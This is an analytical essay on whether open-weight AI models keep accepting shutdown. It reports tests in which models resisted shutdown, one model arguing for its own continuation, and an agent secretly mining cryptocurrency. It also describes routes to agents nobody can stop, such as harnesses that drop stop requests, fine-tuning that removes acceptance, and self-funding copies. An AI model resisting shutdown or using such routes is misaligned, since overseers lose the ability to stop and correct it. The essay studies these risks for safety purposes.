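Models don't always accept shutdown, even before anyone modifies them. The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Its researchers gave thirteen models maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model learned that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

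The results changed a great deal when the prompt told the models to allow the shutdown. GPT-5 then never resisted and o3 resisted 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt said that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that the original instructions were ambiguous, because the user had asked for the maths and the shutdown would prevent it. The team's post, *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,000 runs of each version. Anything other than immediately running the command counted as a failure to comply.

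- With the original instructions, Gemini complied 7 per cent of the time.
- With a warning that a shutdown might come and that it should allow it, Gemini complied 84 per cent of the time.
- When the prompt said that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and explained how to comply, Gemini did so every time.

Gemini still complied every time when the team added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. When the shutdown request came after the maths was finished, all three models complied every time.

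Commenters on the post disagreed about what this shows. One argued that a model is doing the reasoning safety researchers worry about when it works out that staying on helps it finish a task, and that fixing one case with a clearer prompt won't prevent the next. A defender of the post replied that models are much less dangerous if people can set their priorities in plain language. Both accepted that wording made a large difference, which matters for open-weight models because whoever runs a copy writes its prompt.

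Newer models do better, at least when they can check who is asking. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents and developers working on software, then observed how a model responded. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the software to check a digital signature showing that the request came from its trusted operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, 0.8 per cent of replies didn't comply on one set of tasks, 1.4 per cent on another and 3.6 per cent on the third.

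The third set, Terminal-Bench 2, contains tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. The researchers also ran these tasks without giving the models any way to check the stop request, and separately hid forged stop requests in files that the models read.

| Model | Kept going despite a checkable request | Kept going despite an uncheckable request | Stopped for a forged request |
|---|---|---|---|
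| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The three models at the top come from companies that publish their models' weights, so the models people can most easily modify start with somewhat weaker shutdown acceptance. Publishing the weights can't have caused the difference, since nobody had altered these models.

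Roughly a quarter to a third of the replies that didn't comply put the task first or said it was nearly finished, though on Terminal-Bench 2 the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious. Kimi treated a warning about its token budget, which included an order to stop, as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In recordings of real developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the replies that didn't comply came after the software had confirmed that the request was genuine. These tests cover only what a model does once a request arrives, so a model that talked its operator out of making one would still get a perfect score.

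### Fine-tuning for some other purpose

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model want it to be better at something, such as answering customers' questions or writing code, and have no view on whether it should accept shutdown. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such fine-tuning most directly in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four small open-weight models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) on maths or programming, then compared each with its original on fifteen traits. Two of these traits, corrigibility and "survival instinct" (a preference for staying in operation), bear directly on shutdown.

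The size of the change depended on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, shifted scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points. A shift of about that size would move a model that accepted correction in 80 out of 100 questions to 75 or 85. Scores rose about as often as they fell, and the largest changes were a fall of 26 points and a rise of 18. The group of traits that includes corrigibility and survival instinct was among the most affected.

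The other method, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, shifted scores by only 1.53 points on average. Three of the sixty combinations of model and trait clearly changed, and none involved corrigibility or survival instinct.

Developers who want to keep a model's original dispositions can also add a penalty for drifting away from them:

training loss = error on the new task + β × distance from the original model's answers

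A larger β penalises changes to the model's other behaviour more heavily. In two of the models, the strongest penalty tried cut the average drift across a finer set of scores from 4.68 points to 2.29, but it reduced desirable changes as well as undesirable ones.

This is reasonable evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't usually remove shutdown acceptance. However, the corrigibility scores come from questionnaires, and a small model's answers about shutdown may be poor predictors of what a large agent would do in the middle of a task.

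The side effects of training can be hard to predict. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 examples, that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. The datasets covered eight behaviours, including talking as if resisting shutdown. When 21 machine learning researchers read samples of the data and guessed which behaviour it would cause, they were right 63 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because many datasets caused several behaviours.

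The researchers read samples from 64 of the datasets. Only eight had been designed to produce shutdown resistance, but 67 per cent of the 64 made the model more likely to express it. Ye and colleagues think this is because the small model originally answered questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a stock refusal, and almost any further training made it engage with them instead. If so, some of what looks like shutdown acceptance in small models is a stock response that further training easily removes.

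These results don't show how often ordinary data has this effect, because the search kept only datasets that changed behaviour. The effects were often modest, some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training, and the tests covered single replies rather than actions. But similar accidents also happen in large commercial models. Ye and colleagues cite business training data that Anthropic later found had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

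The evidence on refusal of harmful requests is older and more extensive. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarise work from 2023 and 2024 showing that training a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training.

### Deliberate removal

Developers have tried to make refusal survive tampering, with limited success. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that simple attacks on two leading safeguards raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent, depending on the model and the test.

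Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model in the first place is a more promising defense against hostile fine-tuning, but it is unlikely to preserve shutdown acceptance. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered such material out of the text its models learned from, and the resulting models appeared to withstand more hostile fine-tuning than earlier researchers had tried on theirs. It is hard to make a model an expert in a dangerous subject it has never read about. To resist shutdown, however, a model only needs to know that a stopped program can't finish its work, and an agent that can plan a long task can hardly avoid knowing that.

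Few developers check how well their open-weight models resist tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose makers had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. Research groups had also each used different attacks and measures, so nobody could compare the defences. In response, *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering.

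All of the evidence above concerns harmful requests or dangerous knowledge. The closest evidence on shutdown comes from adding self-preservation to a model, which is a bigger change than removing its acceptance of being stopped. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to treat its own continued operation as worth preserving, then testing it in conversations about shutdown and replacement. In one, the model was a help-desk assistant at a university that was moving its accounts to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model kept recommending that the university leave the assistant available throughout the move. An AI judge scored this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, but the model did not refuse anything or lie.

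Fine-tuning can make a model argue for its own survival. But no one seems to have published a study in which researchers trained a large open-weight agent to stop accepting shutdown and measured what it then did. Nor does anyone seem to have trained such an agent to keep accepting shutdown and then tried to undo that training.

### Whether refusal is a good guide to shutdown

Developers train models to accept shutdown in the same way they train them to refuse harmful requests. Models learn both behaviours late in training, and both depend on parameters that anyone with a copy can change. If a model is capable of carrying on after a request to stop, further training can reward it for doing so. It is therefore fairly sound to infer that if people can deliberately remove refusal, they can also remove shutdown acceptance.

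The inference is much weaker for accidental loss. Elcock and colleagues found that traits in the same model moved by different amounts and in different directions, so a model that has become less willing to refuse harmful requests might be as willing as ever to stop. Training on thousands of helpful answers could also weaken a model's tendency to decline what users ask without making it less willing to stop. Stopping when told to is a way of following an instruction, so training a model to be more obedient might strengthen it.

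On the other hand, fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to follow instructions. Training one of Elcock and colleagues' models on maths lowered its instruction-following score by almost 12 points. Some agents fail to stop because they put finishing their work first, which training on long tasks rewards. In 2023, Perez and colleagues found that further training on human feedback made models more likely to say they wanted to avoid shutdown, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). These effects work in different directions, and only tests on capable agents could show which is larger.

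### Training aimed at shutdown itself

The most developed attempt to train models to accept shutdown comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley and colleagues. They want an agent to be neutral about when it is shut down, meaning it will not give up anything to make shutdown come sooner or later. It should still try to do well in whatever time it has.

They first tested the idea in 2024, in Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, with a simple agent collecting coins on a small grid. In a later version, by Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the agent can press a button that delays its shutdown, which gives it time to reach more valuable coins. An ordinary reward would teach it to press the button every time. Instead, the agent plays many runs on the same grid and its reward for each coin is:

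reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c / m)

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. The current run is number i, k is the number of available lengths, a is the number of earlier runs that had the chosen length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are two run lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long run three times in a row. On the fourth run, (i − 1)/k is 1.5. If the agent chooses the long run again, a is 3 and the first part of the formula is 0.9^1.5, or about 0.85. If it chooses the short run, a is 0 and the first part is 0.9^−1.5, or about 1.17. So the agent does better by choosing the length it has used less. Since it can't remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as possible. Dividing by m keeps long runs from earning more just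 because they offer more coins.

*Towards shutdownable agents*, a newer account of the project on the forum LessWrong, describes the same training on two open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then tested whether the models would pay to influence their own shutdown, which the training had not covered. An invented example shows how such a choice works:

| | Short run | Long run | Average score |
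|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the shutdown odds alone | 50% chance, score 10 | 50% chance, score 20 | 15 |
| Pay to make a long run likelier | 10% chance, score 9 | 90% chance, score 18 | 17.1 |

A model that only maximises its average score would give up points to influence shutdown, but a neutral model would not, because doing so lowers its score at every possible run length. The training cut the average probability of this choice from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. It was the models' most likely choice on more than half of the test questions before training and on 1 per cent or fewer afterwards. However, Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it had learned something cruder than neutrality.

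This is good evidence that training can reduce a model's interest in delaying shutdown, at least in multiple-choice questions. But the project doesn't seem to have tested whether the neutrality survives later fine-tuning. Producing it took only one pass over 2,048 questions, with 32 runs on each, so a similar amount of opposing training would probably remove it.

Cullen and colleagues hope that neutrality will be sturdier than human values in general, because it is a simple condition and trainers can easily see how long a run was. That might help it survive situations the developers didn't foresee, but it would do little to stop somebody who had the parameters and wanted to remove the neutrality.

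Performance also matters, because users have an everyday reason to remove anything that makes a model worse at its job. Thorstad argues that existing proposals for shutdownable agents greatly reduce performance. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, grid agents trained to be neutral collected 11 to 18 per cent more of the available coins in new grids than ordinary agents. But the measure of usefulness takes the length of the run as given, so it doesn't count coins an agent lost by choosing a shorter run.

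Other proposals are at an earlier stage. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to turn almost any goal into one that accepts correction. Hudson has tested it in language models only through the prompt, which anyone running a copy can rewrite. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes the missing experiment, which is to train models to value corrigibility above everything else and then attack that disposition to see whether it holds.

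### When the software keeps the model running

The software around a model can defeat its shutdown acceptance even if nobody changes the model's parameters. If TEE_HEE's model had agreed to stop, its program would have published that agreement and kept posting. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, a model accepted shutdown by sending back the word "terminate". Something else has to end the program, and they note that the reply does not amount to a lasting shutdown.

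Someone who wants an agent to carry on could write software that does any of the following:

- leaves requests to stop out of the text it gives the model;
- ignores the model's reply when it agrees to stop;
- tells the model that nobody has the authority to stop it.

The first of these is especially hard for a model to overcome. A model typically has access only to the text it receives at each step, so a program can delete a shutdown request from that text. Even a model that accepts shutdown perfectly would then continue, because the request is missing from its input.

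The third would change who counts as authorised. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, the instructions around the model specified the trusted operator. Whoever runs a downloaded copy writes those instructions and could name themselves, or nobody. If they name nobody, a model that sensibly guards against forgeries by distrusting requests it can't verify might ignore everyone. No one in these experiments told a model to resist shutdown. But the three most capable of Palisade's thirteen models resisted in most runs when told only to finish some maths, so an explicit instruction to keep running would probably have a considerable effect on some models.

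Shutdown acceptance still matters in some cases. An agent built on Conway Research's Automaton can run commands on its own server, so a model that received a genuine request could end its own program. Shutdown acceptance also makes a model less likely to lock people out on its own initiative, for instance by renting a second machine so it can keep running if the first is shut down. And it helps a careless owner who wants the agent to stop and has done nothing to prevent a shutdown.

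It helps less when the instructions call for copying. In a comment on the LessWrong post, one of the project's supporters concedes that a neutral agent would create further agents if that looked useful no matter how long it expected to run. The supporter adds that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that an agent would find it hard to make copies that weren't. But a person with the weights and a little money could make such copies without much difficulty.

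### Why it is cheaper to remove than to protect

If a lab wants no copy of its public model to resist shutdown, the model's acceptance of shutdown has to survive anything anyone might do to any copy, but someone who wants to remove it needs to succeed with only one. They can choose when and how to try, and keep trying after a failure without the lab finding out. If they publish the altered model, everyone else can download it without repeating the work.

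*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* estimates that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, such an attack "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". The estimate covers tampering in general and presumably leaves out time spent preparing the data and checking the result. Testing every possible attack before release, by contrast, would take more computing than any developer could afford.

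Accidental loss follows a similar pattern. Suppose 10,000 groups fine-tune a model, each with a one in a thousand chance of destroying its shutdown acceptance. With these invented figures, about ten copies would lose it, and the chance that all 10,000 kept it would be about 1 in 22,000. A lab could do extremely well by ordinary engineering standards and still fail to protect every copy.

However, the training can be worthwhile even if some copies lose the disposition. In the example, 9,990 groups still have a model that will stop when they ask it to. The training sets the default for everyone who has no reason to change it, and a weaker default would affect far more agents than a few deliberate alterations.

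Removing shutdown acceptance also doesn't make a model good at evading shutdown. The help-desk model argued for its own survival but did nothing to secure it. An agent would have to manage money, rent machines and avoid detection to outlast a determined effort to stop it, and a cheap fine-tune doesn't give a model skills it lacks. But AI companies are working hard to make their models better at long, complicated tasks, and *TamperBench* puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

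Anyone who alters a copy still has to pay to run it, and an agent that works around the clock could quickly use tens of dollars of computing. For someone determined to run an agent that nobody can stop, changing the model's disposition toward shutdown is probably one of the cheapest steps.

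## What each reading implies for how long shutdown acceptance lasts

Almost anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can probably remove its shutdown acceptance cheaply. How long the acceptance lasts therefore depends mostly on how many people want it gone and how long they will pay to run the modified model. The three explanations of the crypto agent craze imply different answers to both questions. They also imply different kinds of loss, since a model may stop agreeing to shut down, or it may agree while the software around it keeps it running anyway.

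### If buyers were speculating

Speculators gain nothing from retraining a model to resist shutdown, because coin prices followed the story told about the agent. A promoter could describe an agent as unstoppable on a website or in its prompt in an afternoon. Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that an agent's behavior depends mainly on its harness, meaning the prompts, tool permissions, memory and control program around the model. A developer can turn an existing harness into a noticeably different agent within hours. So most of the 17,000 agents launched on Virtuals probably ran on a convenient standard model with its shutdown training intact.

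Some developers did fine-tune their models to get a distinctive voice, as Andy Ayrey did with Truth Terminal. Such fine-tuning can weaken shutdown acceptance by accident, though ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't remove it.

These agents would also have run only briefly, because an operator who uses an agent to promote a coin has little reason to keep paying for the model once the coin has collapsed. On this reading, the craze produced thousands of agents but very few altered models, and hardly anyone would still be paying for either.

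The infrastructure, which includes computing networks as well as the free toolkits, may last longer. Hu and Rong list Akash and io.net, markets where anyone can rent out or hire computing power, and Phala and Marlin, which combine this kind of market with sealed hardware. A developer can run an agent on an ordinary cloud service and move it to one of these networks when somebody applies pressure, as long as the networks exist and keep getting cheaper. Speculators may therefore have made unstoppable deployment cheaper for people who came later and wanted it more.

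It is hard to tell how large this effect is. Ordinary customers looking for cheap computing might have kept these networks going anyway. Many of the networks also pay suppliers in their own coins, so a price crash can drive suppliers away.

### If buyers wanted protection from operators

Customers who fear the operator have a reason to want the model left unchanged. Someone who deposits money with a sealed agent relies on the certificate that shows which software is running. If the model is well known and runs inside the sealed area, the customer knows roughly what to expect. A version the operator has retrained might secretly send the operator money. Customers who check for retraining would discourage operators from changing the model at all, including its shutdown acceptance.

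The model would then still accept shutdown, even if the software ignored that. Such an agent could also go on trading for years after its makers lost interest. Qu and colleagues cite the developer MiniMax's figure of roughly a dollar an hour for running its M2.5 model, or about $8,760 a year. A vault that held $1 million and charged its depositors 1 per cent a year would take in $10,000, which covers the model and leaves about $1,240 for servers and fees. Depositors could still slowly end the agent's trading by withdrawing their money, since the vault's income would shrink with its deposits.

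Developers can arrive at an agent nobody can stop without ever aiming for one. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a technical paper about giving an agent its own identity on a blockchain, sets out several possible upgrades:

- If the agent earns and spends its own money, its funder can no longer stop it by cutting off support.
- If sealed hardware or a group of computers holds the key, the operator loses control of it.
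- If a committee takes over a task that used to depend on one keyholder, that person can no longer halt the agent.
- If the agent can derive new keys for child agents, it can reproduce.

Each upgrade has an ordinary justification, but together they produce an agent that funds and copies itself and that no single operator can halt, although it still depends on the blockchain it uses. The paper therefore treats a way to vote to pause the agent as a prerequisite for letting it both earn money and copy itself.

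Without some such mechanism, the law can do little after launch. Hu and Rong distinguish an accountability gap, where nobody can find the responsible person, from an incapacitation gap, where that person is known but can't change the running system. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, an Ethereum program that mixes people's coins to hide where they came from. It kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison.

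### If some people want such agents for their own sake

Only on the real-demand reading does anybody set out to remove shutdown acceptance. There is no count of such people, but the arithmetic used earlier for accidental loss also shows how much the count matters. Suppose that N developers have the skill and the money, and that each of them has the same chance p of releasing an agent with its shutdown acceptance removed:

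expected number who do it = N × p

chance that nobody does it = (1 − p)^N

The table uses 10,000 developers. All the figures are invented.

| Chance that each developer does it | Expected number who do | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90 per cent |

If one developer in a thousand is willing, somebody will almost certainly do it. That becomes doubtful only when the expected number of willing developers falls to about three or fewer.

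The speculation reading is about people who bought coins, so it hardly affects the estimate of how long shutdown acceptance lasts. Even if 999 out of 1,000 buyers only wanted a profit, the developers of TEE_HEE, Spore.fun and NAVIR would still have built them, and some people would still be telling Dean Ball that they mean to release swarms. Those cases mostly involve locking an agent rather than retraining its model, but someone prepared to lock an agent is unlikely to object to retraining its model, which is probably easier.

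The calculation assumes that developers decide independently, which they don't. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of some shared obstacle, such as a law that computing hosts strictly enforce, which cuts every developer's chance to 1 in 100,000. Without the obstacle, each developer's chance is about 1 in 500. The expected number of developers who do it is still about ten, but the chance that nobody does it rises from 1 in 22,000 to about 45 per cent. So the near-certainty in the table depends heavily on developers facing no effective obstacle that they all share.

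Such an obstacle would have to keep working, though. If it had an independent 50 per cent chance of being present each year, the chance that nobody had done it after five years would be about 2 per cent. It would also have to deter people who are anonymous or whose government doesn't care.

Developers also reuse one another's work, which raises the number. Hu and Rong note that altered versions of open-weight models, including some with broken safeguards, already circulate on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

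So whether at least one such agent exists depends very little on why people bought agent tokens. How many are running at any moment is another matter, and it depends on how long their backers keep paying:

average number running = number launched per year × average years each one runs

If ten people a year launch an agent and each gives up after a month, an average of less than one agent is running at any time. If each agent runs for five years, the average is 50.

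If the demand is real, committed backers could keep agents running without a rising coin price. Ten enthusiasts with $10,000 each could run one agent for about eleven years at a dollar an hour. If 1 per cent of the $1.87 billion that venture investors put into crypto AI projects had come from people who wanted such agents, it would have paid to run more than 2,000 of them for a year at that rate. It could also have paid for engineers, and a well-built agent is much harder to get rid of than a hobbyist's. But there is little evidence that such wealthy backers exist, and even sincere projects such as Spore.fun can depend on coin prices.

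### If agents earn their own keep

All of this assumes that a person pays the agent's running costs. An agent that covered its own costs would only need someone to want it at launch.

An operator can still shut down an agent that has a crypto wallet by switching off its server. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a June 2026 survey from the multi-university cryptocurrency research initiative IC3, lists the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among the field's misconceptions. It distinguishes "intelligence autonomy", the ability to act on what one perceives and learns, from "execution autonomy", which is resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides neither. It lets the agent pay for things without a person approving each payment, which a program can also do through a bank. Several of the survey's contributors work for blockchain companies, and industry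 partners helped fund it, so the contributors had little commercial reason to play down what wallets do.

Allen and colleagues take the danger seriously. They call agents that nobody can shut down "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents". A developer might build one on purpose, or an agent working for customers might escape and copy itself. They cite tests in which models copied themselves to another place on the same machine, and others in which models completed many of the steps of moving to outside computers but not the whole process. The models had particular trouble with identity checks. Such results go out of date quickly. They also cite an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI capabilities, that the length of task an agent can complete on its own doubles about every seven months. At that rate, agents can handle tasks more than three times as long after one year.

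Qu and colleagues see four remaining barriers to an agent that supports itself:

- **Earnings.** Tests suggest that agents can earn more than they cost on some tasks, but nearly all the tests use single, isolated jobs. Nobody has shown that an agent can do this for months in a real market.
- **Platform rules.** Websites ban automated accounts and use puzzles, identity checks and phone codes to catch them.
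- **Attackers.** Strangers can feed the agent text that tricks it into giving away its money.
- **Change.** Profitable work dries up and prices move, and an agent that rewrites its own methods may make them worse.

In one case they cite, an agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to a LinkedIn post by the man who built it. Running a model around the clock for a week at a dollar an hour costs $168, so at that rate the agent would barely have broken even, before any other costs. Most sellers who take automatic payments through x402 earn far less than this agent did.

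Ball expects competition among agents to push down the price of online piecework until it covers only their running costs, and he suspects that many will turn to crime because it sometimes pays better. Qu and colleagues also worry about crime by agents that adjust their methods to whatever earns the most. An agent may start earning without being asked to. Marino and Juels cite Alibaba researchers who found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency.

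If agents do get past these barriers, the number of people who want them stops mattering much. Suppose ten agents are running, and each month they make new copies equal to 30 per cent of their number while people take down 20 per cent. After a year there are about 31. If the two rates are swapped, about three are left. The rates are invented, but they show why even a small amount of demand could be enough, and how a modest change in how quickly people find and remove agents can turn growth into decline.

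Shutdown acceptance would probably become less common in such a population, even if nobody preferred agents that lack it. Agents that stop when asked would be the easiest to remove, so the remaining agents would increasingly be those whose models refuse or whose software ignores the request.

Developers who want to profit from their agents would tend to keep some control. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to handle the money that copies of an agent earn. The copies can share one wallet with the developer, who can stop them from spending by emptying it. Each copy can instead keep its own wallet and pay the developer a kind of tax, or keep everything it earns. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. Only the shared wallet gives the developer an off switch, and a developer who collects a tax would still have to find and shut down each copy.

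An agent's shutdown may also fail to end the harm it has started. Marino and Juels identify three new kinds of danger that arise when agents can use cryptocurrency:

- **Autonomy.** Nobody can easily block or reverse what the agent does on a blockchain.
- **Anonymity.** Investigators may be unable to connect a wallet to a particular agent, or even tell whether an agent or a person is using it.
- **Automaticity.** A smart contract pays out as soon as someone meets its conditions, so an agent can hire strangers who have no reason to trust it and may not know what it is.

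In one hypothetical case, an agent is told to increase its funds and sets up a pyramid scheme in a smart contract. If the agent then stops on request, the contract keeps taking people's money, so even perfect shutdown acceptance would not help the victims.

Marino and Juels raise objections to their own argument. The harms they describe may just be familiar blockchain crimes committed by agents. The ledger is also public, stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, and Ethereum's managers once rolled back its history after a theft. Marino and Juels answer the first objection by saying that agents act at a scale people can't match and make mistakes nobody intended. That is reasonable, though the real cases they cite are so far mostly expensive blunders and thefts, well short of the schemes they fear. Juels also co-edited the IC3 survey, so the two warnings are not independent.

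### Is a ban the right response?

Ball thinks the arrival of self-sovereign agents is inevitable, and compares it to the arrival of a new species in an ecosystem. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so someone could have cut the power as a last resort. Ball expects that with later agents there will be nowhere that someone could do this. He argues that companies can't impose good training on every other AI developer, so some agents will behave badly.

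He nonetheless thinks a full ban on self-sovereign agents would be a mistake. It would shut well-behaved agents out of lawful work and push them toward crime, much as he thinks the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. He wants every agent to carry a lasting, unique identifier, which would make an owned agent traceable to its owner. If an ownerless agent committed crimes, businesses could refuse to deal with it and the authorities could freeze its assets. Ownerless agents would also face extra limits on buying property or operating machinery. He wants to preserve anonymous speech for people, which complicates the design.

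One Hyperdimensional reader found it outrageous that people in the AI industry call uncontrollable systems inevitable while building them. This is a fair complaint about responsibility. It is also a reason to use "inevitable" carefully, because the developer calculation supports only the claim that some such agents will exist. How many exist still depends on what people do, as Ball agrees. Another reader objected that knowing who is accountable for a decision doesn't tell anyone whether the decision was right.

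Ball's case against a ban also assumes that agents, or the people who launch them, respond to the prospect of lawful income. That seems true of an agent built to make money, but it is doubtful for an artist whose performance is releasing something nobody controls. A registration scheme would do nothing to attract them.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu have proposed a related scheme called Agent ID. A reader of their article objected that an identifier works only if agents present it voluntarily, and that copies of an agent or agents under an attacker's influence could leave it out. Companies that rent out servers could address this by refusing any customer without an identifier, as Ball suggests for large amounts of computing. But the open computing markets that Hu and Rong describe exist partly to avoid such checks.

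An identifier also needs something to refer to. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article, distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an agent's actions to a human owner, from "thick" identity, which tells one agent from another over time. It proposes a new kind of company that AIs run and humans own. That would suit a business, but an agent deliberately released without an owner needs thick identity, which is much harder to establish when the agent can copy itself.

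The economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson propose another route in an essay introduced in Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026). They want to require agents that nobody can trace to an accountable person to hold a certain amount of capital. This responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection that an AI has no money to lose and no body to imprison. If customers insisted that agents hold the capital, it could pay for damage and give the agents something to lose. Criminal agents would have no reason to comply. A newly copied agent could have trouble raising the money, which might slow copying.

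### Which measures work under which reading

Holding developers or operators liable works best when they are easy to find. At a US Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley described this approach as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before, a legal group had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and asked the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. OpenAI could obey such an order, but in Pertsev's case the defendant couldn't change the program, so for sealed agents the law would have to penalize launching one without a way to stop it. Qu and colleagues similarly suggest keeping people liable if they help deploy an agent that lacks required safeguards.

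Allen and colleagues recommend building limits into the infrastructure. A wallet's code can cap how much an agent spends or how often it pays. It can also include a circuit breaker, which automatically suspends the agent's permissions if it suddenly spends much faster than usual or departs from its declared behaviour. Marino and Juels propose similar caps, along with wallets that need a human's signature and off switches for the contracts that agents create. All these can stop an agent even if its model doesn't respond to any request. But a developer has to build them in, and Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone could shut down an agent whose developer didn't.

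Outsiders can still intervene at points an agent depends on, such as payments. Payments through x402 are overwhelmingly in stablecoins, according to Allen and colleagues, and the largest issuers already freeze coins when governments impose sanctions. So the automated economy most likely to support an independent agent runs mainly on money that issuers can freeze. An agent could switch to ether or another coin, but the coin's price would fluctuate and the agent would have to find hosts that accept it.

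| Measure | Agents made to sell coins | Agents sealed against operators | Agents released by people who want no off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to accept shutdown | Mostly lasts, because nobody gains by removing it | Lasts in the model, but helps only if the software passes on requests | The person releasing the agent can remove it |
| Spending caps, freeze buttons and circuit breakers | Seldom needed, since the operator can usually stop the agent | Work well, and customers have reason to accept them | Builders leave them out |
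| Liability | Works if the operator is traceable | Has to apply before launch | Deters only people whom the courts can reach |
| Identifiers | Help to trace fraud | Work, because the agents need customers | Work only where hosts and payment firms insist on them |
| Freezing stablecoins and refusing to host | Work, though other measures are simpler | Work, but may trap depositors' money | Make agents fewer and shorter-lived |

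To serve people who only want protection from operators, the main task is to make a sealed agent with a freeze button as easy to set up as one without, which is mostly an engineering job.

Qu and colleagues say that control by cloud companies, platforms and governments "affects prevalence, not existence", and that a few agents which are hard to remove could still do disproportionate harm, as early computer viruses did. Prevalence still matters, because more agents means more chances for one to find a reliable income. Hosts and payment firms can make an agent more expensive to run and get it taken down sooner, without knowing whether its model would accept shutdown.
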